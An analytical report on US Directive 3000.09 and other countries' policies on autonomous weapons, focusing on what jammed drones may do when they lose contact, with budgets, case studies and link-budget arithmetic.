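Directive 3000.09 governs how the US Department of Defense develops, buys and uses weapons with autonomous functions. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no country had published such a detailed policy before. The first version, from 2012, had a rule on lost contact, but the January 2023 version has none. What a jammed American drone may do now depends on definitions and on who has approved the weapon. The directive does not apply to other agencies, such as the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

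### The lost-contact clause of 2012

The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and updated its titles and references in 2017. That version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on board uncrewed platforms, or integrated with them, to make sure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the weapon would not select and engage any target or specific target group that an authorised operator had not already selected.

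This meant that when a drone heading for a supply truck lost its link, it could finish the attack by terminal homing only if the operator had already marked the truck. Otherwise it could return, circle, land or destroy itself, but it could not look for a truck on its own. The word "degraded" extended the rule to a poor link, so the software also could not choose a target because the video had frozen.

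Despite the clause, the directive allowed a weapon intended for use outside the standard categories to choose its own targets, with or without a link, if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding. Engineers could keep a drone out of this review by following the clause.

### What changed in January 2023

The Department of Defense replaced the directive in January 2023, and the new text omits the sentence on degraded or lost communications. Loss of contact now appears only in the definition of "failure", which lists communications degradation and jamming among the possible causes. The old version is still on the Pentagon's website, where a reader could easily mistake it for current policy.

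| | 2012 text, as amended in 2017 | January 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded contact | Design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No specific rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Weapon can't keep to the limits | It ends the engagement or asks an operator | The same |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular tank formation, but not a type or model |
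| Weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | No explicit rule | Needs senior review |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |

Neither Human Rights Watch's comparison nor Scharre's *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) mentions that the clause was removed. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, commented only on the changes he considered most significant. He may have thought the clause redundant, which would be defensible. By definition, a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. A drone designed to start choosing targets when the link drops therefore has an autonomous mode, and the new text requires senior review of any weapon with such a mode unless an exemption applies.

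### Stop or ask

The current rule that comes closest to covering lost contact applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so in that situation it must end the engagement. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons without limits in time and geography.

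But losing the link doesn't by itself trigger this rule. Suppose a commander launches an approved autonomous drone at 2:00 to search a square for tanks for one hour, and jamming cuts the link at 2:10. If the drone finds a tank inside the square at 2:40, it may attack because the commander intended this. At 3:00 it must stop. It must also stop if it leaves the square, although it won't detect this if it is relying on a false satellite position. If refugees enter the square at 2:30, the rule protects them only if the commander made the absence of civilians a condition and the software can detect civilians.

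The directive also does not specify what the drone should do after it stops, so designers can choose whether it lands, returns or destroys itself. The glossary does not define "engagement", so the term is as open to interpretation as "the attack" in Article 57.

The department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 text applies to weapons that use AI, may require more. The "governable" principle calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A drone that nobody can contact meets this requirement only if it detects its own error, and software that has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier will seldom do so. On a strict reading, every AI weapon would therefore need a communications link for recall. The Pentagon could reply that a timer is enough to disengage the drone, much as the "and/or" in the Geneva draft allows. The principle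 would not apply to a Harpy running on conventional software.

### Three hard cases

Suppose first that an operator sends a drone after "any tank in this square". Those tanks are not a specific target group under the 2023 definitions, so the drone is an autonomous weapon if it doesn't wait for the operator's confirmation, even when the link works. The 2012 text didn't define the term, so a manufacturer could have argued that the tanks in one square qualified. Scharre calls the new definition the most significant clarification in the directive.

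A very small square is harder to classify. The semi-autonomous category includes missiles that find their target after launch, if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only targets the operator selected are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A drone could qualify if a scout has just seen one tank and the drone's camera starts searching only over that spot. The directive sets no maximum size for the area. If other tanks are scattered at random, with an average of λ per square kilometre, the chance that an area of A square kilometres contains none of them is

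e^(−λA)

| Area the drone searches | 1 other tank per 10 km² | 1 other tank per km² |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of 200 metres' radius (0.13 km²) | 99% | 88% |
| 1 km² | 90% | 37% |
| Square of 4 by 4 km (16 km²) | 20% | Almost 0 |

The densities are invented. Real tanks also move in groups, so a second tank is more likely to be near the first than the formula suggests. Still, the table shows that enlarging the search area can quickly turn a search for one tank into a choice among several. A drone sent to the 200-metre circle is much like a homing missile, but the 16-square-kilometre area would very probably contain more than one tank, even at the lower density.

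The second case is the jammed drone that loses its lock on a marked truck and hits a similar one. If its makers intended it to look for a similar vehicle, it needs the review. If the tracker jumped by accident, the result depends on the version of the directive. The 2012 clause required designers to prevent a drone without a link from engaging the second truck, so a tracker they knew was prone to jumping would arguably have broken the rule. The 2023 text treats the jump as a failure and requires designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The duty to stop or ask helps only if the software recognises that it has lost the first truck.

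The third case is a drone with one mode that waits for the operator's confirmation and another that selects targets by itself once the link fails. The army promises to leave the second mode switched off. According to Scharre, the 2023 wording makes clear that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs the review, and he gives the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defence system as examples of weapons with several modes. Commanders in the field also may not use or modify a weapon in a way that requires senior approval unless they have that approval.

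A drone like Anduril's Altius is a harder case. According to Just Security, its software could select targets if somebody removed the confirmation step. If nobody intends the drone to act alone, it has no autonomous mode in the directive's sense and doesn't need the review. Removing the step later would be a modification that needs approval, but it might only mean changing one setting, and a unit that keeps losing drones to jamming would be tempted to change it.

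### The senior review and its exemptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. At both stages, the officials check that the design keeps the weapon within the intended time and area and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they also look for realistic tests that include enemy action and proof that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

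An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the original approval. If a drone is updated every month, someone has to judge each time whether the update requires a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the review, as are weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers. Operator-supervised weapons that attack objects rather than people are also exempt when they defend bases, crewed vehicles or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. Since 2023, this exemption has also covered the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

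Loss of contact matters most for these supervised weapons. Scharre explains that the 2012 exemption covered only weapons located with people, who could shut them down by hand if they malfunctioned. Since 2023, a base has been allowed to rely on a supervised weapon elsewhere on its network, but a remote operator can't stop the weapon once jamming cuts the connection. The directive defines a supervised weapon by how its makers designed it, so a gun that lost contact would arguably keep its exemption, and no clause expressly requires it to cease fire. A commander might want it to keep firing, since otherwise an enemy could stop the gun by jamming the network and then attack the base with missiles.

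Scharre also noticed that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. On a broad reading, a supervised drone escorting another drone could attack a radar truck that threatens the other drone, even if no one has fired at either drone.

The directive exempts some weapons, including mines and manually guided munitions, such as those an operator steers through a wire. The exemption presumably covers a fibre-optic drone that a pilot flies all the way to impact, but not one with software that takes over when the cable snaps.

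The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials requested a waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Now any one of four officials can request one. The waiver clause no longer mentions an exception for the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct that review. A waiver does not cover the duty to stop or ask. An American force under heavy jamming could therefore get a waiver to field an unreviewed drone that chooses its own targets, but the drone would still have to stop at its commander's limits.

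The directive regulates these weapons without banning any of them. When the 2023 version came out, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch objects to the lack of a ban. It notes that the directive allows even weapons that target people, after a review, and does not define its central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, the US government has called the phrase deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the situation.

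### How often has the Pentagon used the review?

In March 2019, more than six years after the senior review was created, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also said in a report that year that it knew of none. After the 2023 revision, the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* concluded that the review still appeared never to have been used.

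DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reported that the Pentagon repeatedly declined in 2023 to comment on particular weapons. One senior official said that August, "We have started that process", but added that the matter was not unclassified. The known total is zero up to March 2019, and no later figure appears to be public.

The zero is hard to interpret. The military may have built nothing that needed the review. American ships have had guns that select incoming missiles for decades, but these defensive weapons are exempt. Or officials in some programmes may never have asked whether their weapon needed the review. Scharre notes that before 2023 nothing in the purchasing process required them to consider this. They now have to document why a weapon is exempt. A yearly count of reviews and exemptions, even without the weapons' names,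 would help outsiders judge how much the procedure constrains the Pentagon.

As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the United States had authorised an offensive weapon to act fully autonomously, and no Pentagon statement ruling this out. Because the Pentagon refuses to discuss reviews, the absence of reports is weaker evidence than it would be if the Pentagon were more open.

### The order to rewrite the directive

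On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on AI in national security. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and called for yearly reviews after that because AI changes quickly. The deadline fell on 3 September.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He was mainly concerned about friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. A host country might restrict American bases or flights after such an incident, so an enemy could manipulate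 a hastily fielded weapon to cause one.

Gallego asked whether the department had assessed the risk of such a provocation, and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He gave no example of an enemy trying it, and none of his six questions dealt directly with lost contact. He wanted answers by 26 June. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the week after the letter that he had not heard back.

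The directive doesn't require a human operator in the loop, since the senior review exists to approve weapons that act without one. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", which may describe current practice. Horowitz, who was less worried than Gallego about the rewrite, told NOTUS that the 2023 text could adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but he saw a chance for Congress to put human decisions on the use of force into law.

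No updated directive or news report of one appears to have come out since the September deadline, so it is unknown whether the Pentagon has finished the update or whether a new text would restore a rule on lost contact. A small change elsewhere in the directive could matter just as much. If the Pentagon widened "specific target group" to include all tanks in a stated area, the drone sent after "any tank in this square" would become semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.

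Congress may also change the rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill for 2027 that would write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft encourages the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons, but it would require systems to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, and to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. A drone built to hunt without a link would have trouble meeting these conditions, unless the law required supervision only while the link worked. The weapons would also have to keep records of how they selected targets, which is difficult for a weapon that explodes while out of contact. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June, and its final wording may differ.

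### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive covers what the Pentagon may build and field. A separate publication on joint targeting sets out the armed forces' procedures for deciding what to attack. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the text and reported in June, in an article carried by NDTV, that a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates an action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

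The reasons Bloomberg quoted are speed and competition, not jamming. Heavy jamming would make monitored systems completely autonomous unless they stopped when the link failed. Bloomberg quoted no passage on what a weapon should do when its link fails.

The doctrine is also more cautious than these phrases suggest. It warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and put more emphasis on reducing harm to civilians. A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The chapter on the future describes what the military may need later and doesn't authorise any weapon. An autonomous drone would still have to pass the directive's review,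 or get a waiver, before American forces could field it.

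## What are armed forces choosing in doctrine and purchases?

The April doctrine describes weapons that the Pentagon may need later. Orders and budgets show what governments are paying for now, but they are hard to interpret because "autonomous" can describe both an unarmed boat that steers itself and a drone that hunts for trucks. For each weapon, it matters whether it may pick a target once the link is gone, whether anyone can call it off, and who made that choice. The table covers the first two points for six weapons already in use. The entries for the Saker Scout and the Lancet come from the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*.

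| Weapon | Picks a target with no link? | Can anyone call it off? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 (United States) | No, an operator picks it | Yes, while the link works | The manufacturer |
| Harop (Israel) | Only radars | Yes, while the link works | The manufacturer |
| Harpy in autonomous mode (Israel) | Yes, radars | No | The manufacturer, and nobody disputes it |
| Saker Scout (Ukraine) | Reportedly, 47 types of equipment, and infantry | Unclear | Financial Times |
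| V2U (Russia) | Reportedly | Unclear | Ukrainian intelligence |
| Lancet (Russia) | Unclear | Unclear | Financial Times |

### American money for "autonomy"

The Pentagon launched its Replicator initiative in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones. It requested $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2025 and later absorbed the initiative into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion, about 237 times as much.

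The two figures are not comparable. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new one combines all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so part of the increase presumably comes from counting existing work in one place. The group would also have up to five years to spend the money, or less than $11 billion a year if it spent evenly. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* describes a mix of systems, from small expendable aircraft to uncrewed ships. The total does not show how much would go to weapons that choose their own targets.

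The $53.6 billion is also only a request. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the administration for moving core defence priorities into one-time spending. It recommended almost $92 billion more in regular annual spending than the administration requested, spread over munitions, shipbuilding, drones and several other areas. Annual funding matters for weapons whose software changes every month, because a single large payment can buy many drones but they must be retrained and retested every year afterwards.

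Under Replicator, the Pentagon paid to protect communications links as well as to reduce the need for them. One of the first weapons it named was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition whose operator picks the target on video and can call off the attack. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, also hired companies to keep drones connected when networks fail and to let large groups of them coordinate.

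The same office ran a project called Artemis to test long-range attack drones, and asked for aircraft that could operate with disrupted communications and no satellite navigation. A contract can require this without requiring the weapon to select targets, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates meets the condition. A buyer who wanted to rule out machine selection would have to add a separate term to the contract.

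Army plans are equally ambiguous. The acting secretary of the Army ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. "Fires" is the military term for artillery, rockets and similar weapons, so the phrase could mean a launcher that drives itself to a firing position and waits for orders, or a munition that finds its own target.

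Buying drones in bulk pushes armed forces towards letting machines select targets, even without jamming. The Pentagon wants a single operator to direct several drones at once. Suppose one operator supervises 50 drones, and each finds one possible target during a ten-minute attack. If the operator needs 30 seconds to study each picture, they can check only 20 targets in time, even with a perfect link. The other 30 drones must wait or strike without a check. Drones in a swarm also have to communicate with one another, so jamming can break up a swarm even if each drone can find a target by itself. Fox News notes that fully autonomous coordination at scale remains difficult where communications can be disrupted.

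The US command for Latin America is setting up its own autonomous warfare organisation, whose priorities include countering what it calls narcoterrorism. Its drones may face little jamming, because drug-trafficking groups are unlikely to have jammers like a Russian brigade's. Jamming would therefore be a poor reason for letting those drones choose targets alone.

### A command without a commander

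In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the Pentagon's drone programmes under a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). The manager reports to the deputy secretary of defense and took over DAWG and the Defense Innovation Unit (Military Times 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer.

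His reasons were speed and cost. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him saying "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He concluded from Ukraine that an army needs a system built to adapt quickly more than it needs any one type of drone (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent obtained the team's memorandum of 30 November for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build up "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and win "the cost exchange",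 meaning that the enemy should lose more money than the United States does. Hitting the wrong truck costs the attacker no more than hitting the right one, so an organisation that judged itself by cost alone would have little reason to count mistakes.

Accounts differ on whether Congress must approve a new combatant command. Vincent writes that a new command must be authorised by law. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days. It adds that the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and that the special buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The memorandum says the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress passes no legislation. Senators have a rival plan for a robotics command with more limited buying powers, but the House had not adopted it at the time of the National Law Review article.

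Hegseth's plan would move decisions and money closer to frontline units, which suffer from jamming and have the strongest reason to ask for drones that work without a link. It would also speed up software changes. Directive 3000.09 would still require senior approval for these drones, but faster changes would make that requirement easier to overlook.

Hegseth also said that realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat" would show which systems to expand, Military Times reported. Combat testing is attractive because it can reveal faults that training does not, as it did with the HX-2 in Ukraine. But when a weapon selects its own targets without a communications link, a failed combat test may kill civilians, and engineers may have no images from the drone to help them work out why.

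### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to limit what a weapon may do. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had a Pentagon contract that barred using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

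Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that autonomous weapons might prove vital to national defence, but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon said that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, and that no company should dictate how it makes operational decisions. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should set the limit than about the weapons themselves.

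The Pentagon has a serious argument against letting suppliers limit how it uses their products. Commanders answer to an elected government, and they can't plan a campaign around software whose maker might restrict it halfway through. Planning would be even harder if a dozen suppliers each forbade different uses. But "lawful" does not specify how often a weapon may be wrong, and the maker of a model knows a good deal about how it fails. The Pentagon also writes its own rules on autonomous weapons and can waive them, so a company that relied on those rules would have no protection if they changed.

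NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered the rewriting of Directive 3000.09, requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is aimed at suppliers' "kill switches" and leaves the military free to build its own recall signal. Nguyen and Horowitz write that the memorandum also calls for AI that people can monitor while it runs and cut off when it goes wrong. Both this provision and the Pentagon's "governable" principle are hard to reconcile with a drone that has lost every link.

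The dispute has less to do with jammed drones than the phrase "autonomous weapons" suggests, because large language models such as Claude normally run in data centres, which a drone without a link can't reach. Such a model could help planners choose targets before launch or coordinate a swarm while it stays in contact, but the recognition program on a small drone is different and much smaller. Anthropic's limit also applied only to its own model, and the Pentagon could buy from other companies. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing access to one of the world's leading AI companies.

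### Britain's "context-appropriate" human

Britain's policy is worded more strictly than that of the United States, but the rule itself is not necessarily stricter. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". In 2024 the government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. But it defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility, and the government judges how much involvement is enough. A drone that searched for trucks after losing its link could therefore not count as fully autonomous, if ministers decided that choosing its area and setting its timer was enough involvement for that situation.

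Other official phrases are similarly flexible. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" with "appropriate human oversight", the wording in British military AI rules of November 2024. A commander can exercise judgment entirely before launch, but oversight more naturally means watching while the weapon works, which is impossible without a link. Read literally, the British phrase would be harder to reconcile with a jammed drone than the American one, but "appropriate" leaves both open to interpretation.

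At the end of May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose the targets. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one. He said some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. He insisted that his view fitted current policy, and he may well be right under the definition Britain gave the United Nations. The report does not show that the government has changed its rules.

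Carns's reason is incomplete, because an enemy's lack of scruples harms Britain only if British forces hit far fewer targets when a human must choose them. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting would put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility and the protection of civilians.

By contrast, Britain added human control to an older weapon. The Royal Air Force bought the Brimstone missile to destroy columns of tanks, and the missile uses its own radar to find armoured vehicles in an area that the crew has set. In Afghanistan, where the war was fought among civilians, the air force could not use it because the rules of engagement required a person to pick the target. Britain therefore paid for a version with an added laser seeker, so that someone could mark a particular vehicle.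 The Taliban had few jammers, so Britain gave up little by having a person choose the target.

The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, promises more than £5 billion for autonomous systems over four years. The items with published prices total about £4.8 billion. The two largest are a partly uncrewed fleet (at least £1.3 billion) and mine hunting (£1.1 billion). About £1.3 billion, a little over a quarter, goes to aircraft, drones and ground vehicles that attack or could carry weapons. The fleet money would also pay for uncrewed ships that carry missiles.

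| British project | Money | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Land Lethality Pipeline | £400m | Cheap expendable autonomous systems and weapons |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | £300m | The start of an autonomous jet programme |
| Project NYX | £220m | Up to 24 armed drones that fly with Apache helicopters |
| One-way attack drones | At least £210m | Low-cost, long-range munitions |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | £150m | Vehicles for various roles, including close combat |
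| Air-launched effects | £50m | Payloads such as swarms of small drones |

The list does not specify for any of these projects who picks the target once the link fails. NYX costs roughly £9 million per drone, including development, so the army will presumably program it to come home when it loses contact. A cheap one-way drone is not built to return, so its designers can choose only between finishing an attack, searching and wasting the drone. Long-range one-way drones mostly need coordinates for buildings and depots. The question of who picks the target is most pressing for the expendable weapons in the Land Lethality Pipeline, which the army would use against moving vehicles.

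The UK government also gives £100 million to Taskforce RAID, a unit that is to bring AI quickly into the armed forces. One of its four tasks is to provide an advantage "in denied and degraded environments". The description of this task is about understanding the electromagnetic environment, for example who is transmitting and where, rather than fighting without a link. A separate task covers swarms.

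Britain is spending on uncrewed and autonomous systems before it has finished the rules for them. In February 2026 the government began a review of how it regulates these systems, and the June plan promises new policy on the responsible use of AI. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that ministers exempted Taskforce RAID from standard financial and procedural controls. The group, which campaigns against armed drones, also reports that the defence ministry replaced its AI ethics panel with a new expert group. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, called the plan's emphasis on autonomy "a bold bet on technological solutions" with no margin for error if procurement is slow (RUSI's *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026)). Because the ministry has cut other weapons to pay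 for drones, it will find it harder to hold the drones back until the rules are finished.

### Ukraine and Russia at the front

Ukrainian ministers usually present autonomy as help for a person who still chooses the target, and the largest known purchases fit that description. The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones Ukraine bought in 2024 used AI mostly for navigation and homing. In 2025 the Pentagon paid Auterion, an American-German company, about $50 million for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, which keep a drone on a target that its operator has already marked. Each kit costs about $1,500, roughly twenty times the price of The Fourth Law's module, so a buyer with a fixed budget must choose between a few capable kits and many simple ones.

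Weapons that choose their own targets are also in use, apparently on a smaller scale than these purchases. The Financial Times reports that Ukraine's military uses Twist Robotics' Saker Scout drone to find and strike infantry and 47 preset categories of equipment. Its use against infantry would fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jammed. CSIS had found no full autonomy on the battlefield in 2025. Practice may have changed since then, or the two news reports may describe what the software can do, while CSIS described what crews let it do. Neither news report gives a number of launches.

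It is also unclear who in Ukraine makes these decisions. Units exchange points for equipment, and companies update their software in direct contact with crews, so a brigade could probably acquire a drone with a search mode without any minister deciding that the army should use one. In the United States, a similar change would at least have to go through a written procedure, even if outsiders never heard about it.

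On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones sent against an oil facility in Russia hit one in Latvia, a NATO member. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had discussed another theory, in which the drones were confused, possibly by jamming, and locked onto the Latvian site by themselves because they mistook it for their target. The first explanation points to a fault in navigation, while the second also points to a fault in target recognition, which would need a different repair. No published evidence shows which is correct. In either case people had chosen the intended target, so requiring a human choice before launch would not have prevented the accident. A recall signal might have, if someone had noticed the drones' course in time.

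Russia's official position is that each state decides what form human control takes, which leaves its army free to use almost any weapon. Information about the weapons it uses comes mainly from Ukraine, whose intelligence service says that the V2U drone selects targets onboard. Investigators can take apart a captured drone and find a camera and a processor powerful enough for target recognition, but it is harder to prove from the parts which mode the crew had switched on. Ukraine also has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as uncontrolled, but its claim gets some support from the July 2026 strike that independent experts attributed to a Russian drone acting alone.

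It is less clear whether the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, chooses its own targets. The Financial Times writes that Russia is thought to use versions with advanced computer vision to strike autonomously, but that the level of human involvement is unclear. If an operator marks the target and the software tracks it, the Lancet is a semi-autonomous weapon like the Auterion drones. Footage of a strike cannot show whether a person or a program chose the vehicle, because the final dive looks the same in both cases.

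### Israel and China

Israel accepted onboard target selection decades before the war in Ukraine, but only for a narrow class of targets. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, was built to attack radars that switch on briefly and then move, deep in enemy airspace where nobody could usefully supervise it. The company sold it to several countries, including China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

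The same manufacturer's later Harop can still home on radar signals by itself. It also carries a camera and a two-way link, so an operator can pick other targets, abort the dive and send the drone back to circling. The company seems to think that a machine may look for a signal that hardly any civilian object emits, but that a person should choose among vehicles and buildings. It probably had commercial reasons for the design too, because a drone that can attack many kinds of target sells to more customers. When jamming cuts the link, the Harop can attack only radars, a limit its buyers have accepted.

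China has called for a ban that covers only weapons hardly anyone would build. Its 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks listed five features of these weapons: they are lethal, no person intervenes at any point in the mission, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone with a target profile for tanks doesn't kill regardless of target, so it falls outside the list even if it has no communications link. China also said that year that it wanted to ban the use of such weapons, not their development.

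In a second paper, in 2022, China kept those features as the mark of an "unacceptable" weapon and added a category of acceptable weapons, which remain under human control and can be suspended at any time. A drone that hunts for tanks after losing its link is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it also lacks the features of an unacceptable weapon, because it discriminates between targets and need not learn anything in flight. The two papers therefore leave open the case that matters most under jamming. China's armed forces have had a weapon of roughly this kind since they bought the Harpy in the 1990s, and they later displayed Chinese drones that closely resemble it.

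## Can a weak or intermittent link keep a human in control?

In its 2022 paper, China accepts weapons that people can suspend at any time. Suspending a weapon requires a link, but the link doesn't have to carry video. An order to stop fits into a few hundred bits, and a small picture of a truck into about ten thousand. If messages this small can get through jamming that blocks video, an army has an option between a drone that a pilot steers to impact and one that finds and attacks targets on its own.

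### Why a slow message survives

A receiver reads each bit by adding up the energy that arrives while the transmitter sends it. At 2 million bits a second, roughly the rate of live video, each bit lasts half a microsecond. At 200 bits a second it lasts five milliseconds, so with the same transmitter power it carries 10,000 times as much energy, while the jamming noise is no stronger than before. In symbols,

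E_b / J_0 = (W / R) / (J/S)

where E_b is the energy per bit, J_0 the jamming power per hertz, W the bandwidth, R the data rate and J/S the jamming-to-signal ratio at the receiver. Reliable reading takes a value of about 10. With the same power and bandwidth, cutting R from 2 million to 200 raises the value ten-thousand-fold, or by 40 decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten. By the square law for distance, a jammer in open space must then be about 100 times closer to have the same effect.

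The transmitter must still spread the slow message over the whole bandwidth, in a pattern that the receiver knows and the enemy doesn't. Otherwise the jammer could concentrate its power on the narrow band that the message occupies.

Suppose a drone transmits with 1 watt over a 20-megahertz bandwidth, and a 100-watt jammer stands beside the target, ten kilometres from the operator. The table shows how far away the operator can still read the drone's signal, and how long it takes to send a 100-by-100-pixel picture compressed to 10,000 bits.

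| Data rate (bits a second) | Resistance to jamming compared with video | Reach | Time to send the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 (live video) | 1 | 1 km | 0.005 seconds |
| 50,000 | 40 times (16 dB) | 6 km | 0.2 seconds |
| 2,000 | 1,000 times (30 dB) | 32 km | 5 seconds |
| 200 | 10,000 times (40 dB) | 100 km | 50 seconds |

The drone would lose contact beyond the horizon well before 100 kilometres, but it only needs to reach ten. Its video would fail one kilometre into the flight, but at 2,000 bits a second it could still send a small picture every five seconds from right above the target.

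The operator's answer is harder to get through, because the drone receiving it is flying towards the jammer. If the operator also transmits with 1 watt, at 200 bits a second, the drone can read the answer until it is about 900 metres from the target. According to CSIS, Ukrainian software could already lock on in combat from one kilometre, so an operator could approve a target over a thin link at about the point where terminal homing takes over.

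Engineers already lower bit rates to keep weak or jammed links working. A RAND study for the US Air Force, *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations* (Ghashghai, 2004), describes a military data link that drops from about 270 million to 10 million bits a second under jamming and gains about 14 dB, as the formula predicts. For spacecraft, The Aerospace Corporation's *Communications system jamming resulting in denial of service and loss of availability* lists lower bit rates for emergency commands as one way to restore contact when the main receiving path fails.

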